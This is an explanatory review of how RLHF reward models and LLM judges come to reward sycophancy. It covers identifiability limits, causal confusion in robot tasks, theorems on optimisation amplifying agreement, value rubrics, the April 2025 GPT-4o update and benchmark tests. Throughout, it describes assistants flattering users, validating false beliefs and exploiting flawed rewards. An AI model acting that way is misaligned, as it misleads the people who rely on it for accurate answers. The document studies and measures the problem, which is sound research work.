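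No algorithm can recover how strongly raters prefer a reply from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters value a reply at 3, half value it at −1, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The reply's average value is 1, and it wins half the time. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but the reply would still win half the time. Both cases produce the same data, no matter how many comparisons anyone collects.

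This isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if differences between raters act like the same kind of random noise on every reply. They also point out that a rule that weights intensity heavily would favour whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. In the terms used earlier, the Borda count is a form of aggregation with weights that nobody chose.

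Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of jailbreaks, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. On helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness model's accuracy was about chance, at 49.5%, while the combined model's was 68.2%.

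The 25.1% comes from a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues altered to make the problem appear. With the original labels, the combined model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, because the harmlessness half consisted largely of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Different criteria are less of a problem when the conversation reveals which one the rater used, because the reward model can then learn when each applies.

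Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores in place of one number. Scoring replies by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Richer models of this kind still depend on what comparisons can reveal:

- For normally distributed values, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two options cannot show whether raters who value one reply highly also tend to value another, and so turns to choices among three.
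- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairs alone cannot fix both the average and the spread of each reply's score, and adds judgements of single replies against two fixed standards.
- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits several rankings at once. In simulations, its method recovered the true rankings in most settings but failed when there were many of them with highly correlated scores.

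### Causal confusion in reward learning

The ambiguity between weights would matter little if reward models usually learned the right ones. In an early systematic test, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, including reaching a target, spoon-feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They generated robot movements of varying quality and labelled pairs of them using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and a robot controller on the reward model.

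| Task | Accuracy on test pairs, largest training set | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models ranked unseen pairs almost perfectly, but the controllers trained with these models mostly failed. In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it further in one direction also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. On the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. In both tasks, the reward model scored the failed behaviour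 higher than that of a controller trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned score rather than the optimisation.

This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause of a preference. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the misused input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does matter to the task. A developer therefore can't always fix the problem by deleting suspicious inputs. A language model's input is text, so it has no separate input for flattery that a developer could delete.

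Recent studies examine written replies rather than robots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, still lists spurious correlations among the problems that reward models share with automatic measures of text quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measured how scores for preferred answers to mathematics problems varied with length. Scores from standard reward models fluctuated considerably and tended to drop for longer answers. The paper's method separates the features that should determine the reward from those that should not, and its average score barely changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The paper also tested for flattery by adding a sycophantic phrase to the start of some replies, both preferred and rejected, and checking whether the reward model still ranked them correctly. Its method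 was less sensitive to the phrase than strong alternatives. However, a stock opening is easy to detect, so this result gives little evidence of how the method would score a reply that agrees with a user's false claim.

### Whether more data solves the problem

In the two-weight example, collecting more comparisons doesn't help separate the weights if helpfulness and flattery are equal in the new pairs too. A million such pairs would give a very precise estimate of w_h + w_f but no information about w_h − w_f.

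The robot results are more mixed. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching stayed near zero. The larger dataset is also less varied than its number of pairs suggests. Tien and colleagues formed every possible pair from a set of movements, so it has 67 times as many pairs but only about eight times as many movements (324 instead of 40). When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. The true reward for that task depends almost entirely on speed, which the reward model received as an input.

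They also tried collecting pairs where the robot went wrong. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new movements from the current controller, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated the reward model. The controllers still performed poorly. This experiment was preliminary and doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that new pairs may not be enough even when they cover the robot's mistakes. For scratching, it helped to add an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. The reward model's existing inputs were enough to infer this, but it hadn't learned to do so.

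Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF to 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback itself. SHP had much higher connectivity to the test comparisons than HH-RLHF and reached 78.4%, although the gaps between its scores were smaller. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having the lowest connectivity.

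Developers can also construct pairs in which the qualities vary separately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) edits a reply to change mainly one attribute that ought to matter. It also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. In the two-weight example, the predicted preference between replies that differ only in helpfulness depends on w_h alone. A tie between replies that differ only in flattery requires a probability of 0.5, which is possible only if w_f = 0. According to the paper, its edits can change other attributes by accident, and the ties are partly meant to correct this. Pukdee and colleagues add that the Bradley-Terry formula may suit edited pairs poorly, because their guarantee for it assumes that the preferred and rejected replies arise independently.

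Separating pairs also need labels that match what people would want on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models the log-odds of a choice as attention × (difference in considered value) + default, where the default is a pull towards one reply regardless of its considered value. Suppose that 73% of raters choose the flattering reply about the bread plan, which gives log-odds of 1. Perhaps they gave the choice their full attention (1), value the flattering reply 1 unit more and have no default. Or perhaps they would value the candid reply 2 units more if they thought about it, but gave the choice little attention (0.25) and felt a pull of 1.5 towards the warm tone, since 0.25 × (−2) + 1.5 is also 1. The paper proves that explanations of this kind cannot be told apart from comparison probabilities without further assumptions. More labels from equally hurried raters would make the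 73% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

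## What optimising the score does to behaviour

A reward model that gives flattering replies higher scores does no harm until someone uses those scores to train an assistant or choose its replies. The harm then depends on how strongly training optimises the score and how often the assistant already flattered people. Shapira and colleagues give a formula for this and test part of it on public models.

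They start from the usual objective in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

The base policy is the model before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's, and it is 0 if they are identical. The number β is the strength of optimisation: the larger it is, the less the policy loses by moving away from its starting point. The objective has an exact solution:

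new probability of a reply = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training only reweights replies that the base model could already write.

Suppose the bread seller claims that the margin is 43%. The base model agrees half the time and corrects the figure the other half, and the reward model gives 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. With β = 1, agreeing replies have a weight of e, about 2.72, and corrections have a weight of 1. After training, the model agrees in 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 73% of its replies. If the base model had agreed 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised the rate to 2.7%.

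### The covariance theorem and confident models

The first theorem covers any trait of a reply, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. If g measures the trait,

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's replies, is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. For agreement, g is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it corrects. If p is the base model's agreement rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies, the formula becomes

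change in agreement rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

With p = 0.5 in the bread example, the change is 0.25 × 1.72 / 1.86, or 23 percentage points. With p = 0.01, p × (1 − p) is only 0.0099, and the change is 1.7 points.

That factor is why confident knowledge protects a model. A model that nearly always corrects mistaken users produces almost no agreeing replies for training to reinforce. But p describes what the model writes after the user has stated a wrong view. If a model gives the answer "30%" to a neutral question but agrees half the time when the user insists on 43%, then p = 0.5 and its knowledge doesn't protect it.

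Shapira and colleagues write that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. By their formula, this is true only while β is moderate, because the weights grow exponentially.

A similar theorem applies to best-of-N selection. Let U be the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. The probability that the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, so that this reply is selected, is U^(N−1). Selection changes the average of trait g by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). Only the ranking matters, so a lead of 0.01 points has the same effect as a lead of 10.

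The table applies both formulas to the bread example, assuming for best-of-N that every agreeing reply outscores every correction.

| Optimisation | Agreement rate, starting from 50% | Agreement rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| β = 3 | 95% | 17% |
| β = 5 | 99% | 60% |
| Best of 4 | 94% | 3.9% |
| Best of 16 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| Best of 64 | over 99.9% | 47% |

Rewarding agreement can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on prompts where the user is wrong. Suppose that users are right on nine prompts out of ten, that the model agrees half the time on every prompt, and that disagreeing with a user who is right is always a mistake. Rewarding agreement with β = 1 raises the agreement rate to 73% on every prompt. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 68%, but accuracy on the prompts where the user is wrong falls from 50% to 27%. A developer who looked only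 at overall accuracy would miss this decline.

### Average rewards and rare high scores

When optimisation is weak, the condition for amplification is simpler. For small β, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Agreement therefore rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. With β = 0.1 in the bread example, the approximation gives a rise of 2.5 points, which matches the exact result to one decimal place.

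Stronger optimisation gives more influence to the highest scores, so a reward model that gives candid replies a higher average score can still produce a model that mostly flatters. Suppose that every candid reply about the bread plan scores 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Flattering replies then average only 0.5. If half the base model's replies are flattering, training with β = 0.2 reduces that share slightly, to 49%. With β = 1, the share rises to 85%, because the rare flattering reply with a score of 5 has a weight of 148.

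### How raters' bias enters the reward

In this analysis, optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement but doesn't create it, so the next two theorems relate the preference to the raters' choices between mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeing reply with probability P, the log-odds are log(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 for an even split and positive if raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds over all mixed pairs for a prompt.

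If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals this bias. In that case, the reward gap for each pair equals the log-odds for that pair, so the averages are equal too.

The average log-odds can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the agreement is absurd. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.6 for the second, so the average is about −0.09 and the learned reward slightly favours correction. Someone who counted only wins would wrongly expect it to favour agreement.

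Raters rarely fit the formula exactly. The second theorem allows for an average error ε in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, if both the fitted and true probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least the mixed-pair bias minus ε / (δ × (1 − δ)). With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, a bias above 0.22 guarantees that the reward favours agreement. If every mixed pair is alike, a bias of 0.22 means that raters choose the agreeing reply about 56% of the time. There is no guarantee when the bias is below the threshold set by ε and δ. In a constructed example with four replies, the bias is 0.32 and the learned reward still favours correction.

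Both theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. They therefore don't cover the ambiguity between helpfulness and flattery described earlier, which can lead a reward model to reward agreement even if the raters aren't biased towards it.

Balancing the topics in the data wouldn't necessarily remove the bias, because raters may favour answers that agree with the user, whatever the user believes. The reward can favour agreeing with a user who claims that tax cuts always raise revenue, and also with one who claims that they never do.

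Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. A fairly easy test would be to have each prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same replies.

### Tests on public reward models

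To find out how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions from existing quizzes and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

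A reward model with no preference between agreement and correction would favour agreement on about half the prompts, so these reward models lean towards correction overall, though not reliably. The share also counts every prompt equally, regardless of how much higher agreement scores.

The two sets of replies may differ in more than whether they agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that replies written to support the user may sound more encouraging or less hedged, and they did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contains a mistake, either. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

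The second experiment tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model, which received no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Part of this result follows from the design, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the replies. But the experiment also shows that a gap measured on replies written under instruction carries over to replies written without it.

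A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point on the full set of prompts. This result matters most for deployed assistants, but comparing two finished models can't show how much of the change came from the reward gap.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. Too small a penalty leaves some amplification, while too large a penalty changes the policy more than necessary. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

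λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

In the margin example, m₁ / m₀ = e and β = 1, so the penalty λ is 1. It cancels the reward's bias towards agreement and keeps the agreement rate at 50%. In the example with rare high scores, the penalty at β = 1 is 1.76, even though the average reward is already higher for candour. A developer who compared only average rewards would have set the penalty to 0.

This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one from ordinary training, among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base model does. It preserves the relative probabilities within the agreeing replies and within the corrections. But it only stops training from increasing agreement, so if the base model endorses false claims half the time, the trained model will too.

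The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement. It applies only when the user is wrong, so using it requires knowing when that is the case. Penalising agreement on every prompt would teach the assistant to contradict users who are right. Finding a separate λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false claims, which holds sycophancy steady on average.

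Agreement can be implicit, for instance when a reply mentions only the facts that suit the user. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which makes the detector another proxy. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, 2024) had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the minimal penalty, so its practical advantage over a cruder one is unknown.

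### Rubrics that reward validation

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or supervision by other models, which might avoid the raters' biases. But an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that a written rule can introduce the same bias.

The researchers began with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that AI assistants express in real conversations. A language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated how likely a judge would be to encourage sycophancy if it gave too much weight to each value. It put helpfulness in the second-highest of five risk levels. The researchers shortlisted 200 values that combined high risk with frequent use. For each, Claude considered 20 pairs of replies and predicted whether a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer the sycophantic one. The researchers then chose 20 values with distinct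 meanings, including empathy, courtesy, supportiveness and social harmony, from the 50 with the strongest predicted link to sycophancy.

This selection was adversarial by design: the researchers were looking for values that would cause trouble.

Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position." The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The rubrics thus substituted agreement for the values they were meant to measure before any training began, and a judge could follow them faithfully and still reward agreement as support. Anyone who reads the rubrics can see this substitution.

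Each value also had a suppressed rubric, which rewarded its conceptual opposite. For supportiveness, it rewarded honest, critical assessment and challenging the user when warranted. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each of the 40 rubrics and once with a value-neutral judge.

For each training prompt, the model wrote eight replies, and another language model graded them from 1 to 5 against the rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four replies graded 3 and four graded 4 therefore produce essentially the same signal as four graded 1 and four graded 5, so a slight but consistent preference for validation in the grades can have a considerable effect on training.

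After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every version on the same 3,328 messages, using the grader from their audit of human comparisons.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised values, average of 20 | 39.88% |
| Value-neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Suppressed values, average of 20 | 36.93% |

The gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics is 2.95 percentage points. About two of those points are the difference between the emphasised rubrics and the neutral judge. The rest comes from the suppressed rubrics, many of which reward correction outright. The full gap therefore overstates the effect of emphasising a value on its own.

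The effect is small but consistent. All 20 emphasised versions showed inappropriate agreement more often than their suppressed counterparts. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The results for single rubrics are less certain. On the researchers' seven-level agreeability scale, 38 of the 40 versions had confidence intervals that overlapped the neutral judge's.

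Results were mixed across twenty randomly drawn values. Emphasising self-expression rather than suppressing it increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity reduced it. The rubrics may explain the difference. The one for self-expression rewards making the user feel "understood and validated," and the one for intellectual objectivity rewards correcting factual errors directly. The effect on sycophancy depends on how the rubric treats agreement, not simply on whether it names a value.

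Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that this mechanism can operate, not as an estimate of how often it does in deployed systems. They tested one base model with one training algorithm, and they screened the values with a single language model, whose ratings they did not compare with human ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial assistant provides a less controlled example. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

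OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal," which had been restraining sycophancy.

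This would be a failure of aggregation. OpenAI's two accounts give no weights or scores, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and optimisation pushes the assistant towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

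The accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI changed and what its checks missed. The update very likely caused the behaviour, because the behaviour appeared with it and the company reported more balanced replies after restoring the old model.

The two accounts don't establish which part of the update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part." It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two, and neither account reports doing so. People who cite the episode as proof that thumbs-up data makes assistants sycophantic are claiming more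 than OpenAI did.

The episode is more informative about testing. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In such trials, OpenAI looks at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the update had added to training. A trial that measures approval is a poor way to detect an assistant that has learned to seek approval at the expense of accuracy.

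### Training for warmth

In all these cases, the reward or rubric itself could favour agreement. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examined the effects of training only for a warmer tone.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five language models to write more warmly and compared each one with its original version. Because each model was compared with itself, the warm models' worse performance can't be explained by their being weaker models to begin with. An earlier version of the study says that the replies used for training were rewritten under instructions to add warmth and closeness while leaving the facts unchanged. If the rewriting followed those instructions, the models did not become less accurate by learning false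 statements from the new material.

The warm versions nevertheless had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on consequential tasks, and the gap was especially large when users expressed vulnerability. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

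The warm models also validated users' false beliefs 40% more often, according to Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's (2026) summary of their findings. This increase is relative, so if an original model validated 30 false beliefs out of 100, its warm version would validate 42. They also describe warm models as "up to 30% less accurate," but the figure in the paper is in percentage points, so an error rate of 10% could become 40%.

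These effects are far larger than the 2.95-point gap in the rubric experiment, but the studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so the sizes are not comparable. In the warmth study, the rewriting was meant to change the tone of the replies but not their content, yet accuracy changed as well. This is a behavioural counterpart of entanglement. One conjecture is that people who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that the models had learned this association from human text before retraining. Whatever the cause, developers who plan to adjust tone separately can also change how often an assistant is right, even if their target concerns only warmth.

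## Testing a reward model or judge by its scores

The usual test of a reward model uses replies that somebody has already sorted into good and bad. The model scores the replies, and its accuracy is how often the good reply scores higher than the bad one. The test needs only the scores, so outsiders can run it on a commercial judge whose workings are secret.

RewardBench, the most widely used collection of this kind, has become too easy. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes results on it as close to saturation, and *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score at 94%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In every domain except Ties, the model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The last column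 gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model in the paper's comparison.

| Domain | Prompts | What the good reply does | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the request warrants | 96.7 |
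| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | 81.2 |

The leader's average is 84.1. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0 for its own method, so the top score has barely changed.

The Ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. If two equally correct answers get very different scores, something other than correctness is responsible. Viswanathan and colleagues had an older Skywork model score answers to a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly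 above Farah. Djokovic's fame may have raised his score, but nobody tested this.

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several replies. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 replies on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and trivia, and the results correlated with the benchmark at 0.87. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants, and some high-scoring models did badly when they came from a different model family than the assistant they trained. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the study behind another benchmark, RMB, also found only a weak link between pairwise accuracy and later results.

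None of the seven sets of tasks measures how an assistant responds when a user states a mistaken view, and none of RewardBench 2's six domains tests cases where a user's opinion conflicts with the truth. A reward model could therefore do well on the benchmark even if it gives much of its reward for agreeing with the user.

### Style and substance in RM-Bench

A benchmark can show that a reward model is rewarding some other quality instead of correctness, if its designers decide in advance which quality to test. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether length and formatting sway the scores. One reward model in the paper gave 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence, with an added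 clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the good and bad replies, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the better writer. Each reply comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison counts as easy if the good reply has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the bad reply has the more elaborate style.

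*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results for a range of public models, including these four:

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

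The first and last models are 3 points apart on easy comparisons and 28 points apart on hard ones, so they would score about the same on a benchmark made up of easy pairs. The first model does worse than chance on the hard comparisons because it usually scores a wrong reply with more detail and formatting above a correct one with less.

Reward models can learn not to favor length and formatting over correctness. *Skill-RM* reports an average of 92.8% on RM-Bench for the model that leads RewardBench 2. That average requires at least 78.4% on the hard comparisons, even with perfect scores on the easy and normal ones. But RM-Bench varies only length and formatting alongside correctness, so a model that no longer rewards those two may still reward agreement with the user.

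### A crossed test for agreement

The same design works for agreement. The user's claim is true or false, and the reply agrees or disagrees with it. In the bread example, the user says that the margin is 30%, which is right, or 43%, which is wrong. Consider a scorer whose reward is correctness plus agreement, with each worth +1 or −1:

| User's claim | Reply | Correctness | Agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
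| True (30%) | Agrees | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| True (30%) | Disagrees | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| False (43%) | Agrees | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| False (43%) | Disagrees and gives 30% | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The scorer always prefers the correct reply when the claim is true and is indifferent when it is false. If a tie counts as half a success, its accuracy is 100% on true claims and 50% on false ones. On a benchmark where 90% of claims are true, the total is

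0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

If 90% of the claims in a test are true, a scorer that rewards agreement as much as correctness gets a score that looks excellent, and one that rewards only agreement still gets 90%. With equal numbers of true and false claims, their scores would drop to 75% and 50%.

A tester can measure the fault directly. For each prompt, subtract the disagreeing reply's score from the agreeing reply's. The gap is 4 on true claims and 0 on false ones. Agreement pushes the gap up in both cases, while correctness pushes it up on true claims and down on false ones. Averaging therefore isolates agreement, and taking half the difference isolates correctness:

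effect of agreement = (gap on true claims + gap on false claims) / 2 = (4 + 0) / 2 = 2

effect of correctness = (gap on true claims − gap on false claims) / 2 = (4 − 0) / 2 = 2

Statisticians call these main effects. A scorer that rewarded only correctness would have gaps of 2 and −2, so its main effect of agreement would be 0.

Balancing the benchmark is not enough if the tester looks only at accuracy. If the weight on agreement is reduced from 1 to 0.9, the scorer picks the correct reply 100% of the time. But the correct reply wins by 3.8 points when the user is right and by only 0.2 when the user is wrong, and a small bonus for a warm tone could reverse the 0.2-point lead. The main effect of agreement is still 1.8. In a related result, Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every better reply above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good replies.

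A reward model or judge isn't always wrong to give higher scores, on average, to answers that agree with the user. If it can't identify the correct answer on its own and users are usually right, the user's claim is evidence, and it's reasonable for the scores to shift somewhat towards it. A fair test therefore needs questions that the scorer gets right without seeing the user's claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues applied this check to assistants. For a similar reason, the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used on human comparisons separates valid claims from invalid ones.

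*One Bias After Another* (2026) ran a test of this kind on five public reward models, using prompts in which the user suggests an answer. The table shows how often a reward model that had been right switched to the user's suggestion. The four question sets are public quizzes. GSM8K covers school mathematics, and MMLU covers academic subjects.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
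|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |

These rates are high for models that had already preferred the right answer, and they vary widely between subjects. A user's suggestion turned Skywork-Llama-8B away from the right answer on about one question in nine in PlausibleQA and on half of those in mathematics, so a single sycophancy figure for a reward model would mean little. The paper also counts how often a user's suggestion helps a reward model that had been wrong. This matters because a reward model that ignored all suggestions would avoid being misled but would also miss the correct ones.

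### Discriminant validity

An LLM judge often grades several criteria separately, and a tester may want to know whether the grades measure different things, which psychologists call discriminant validity. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking it with the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every pair of measures.

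Here is an invented example in which people and an LLM judge both grade replies for correctness and warmth:

| | People, correctness | People, warmth | Judge, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, warmth | 0.20 | | |
| Judge, correctness | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Judge, warmth | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

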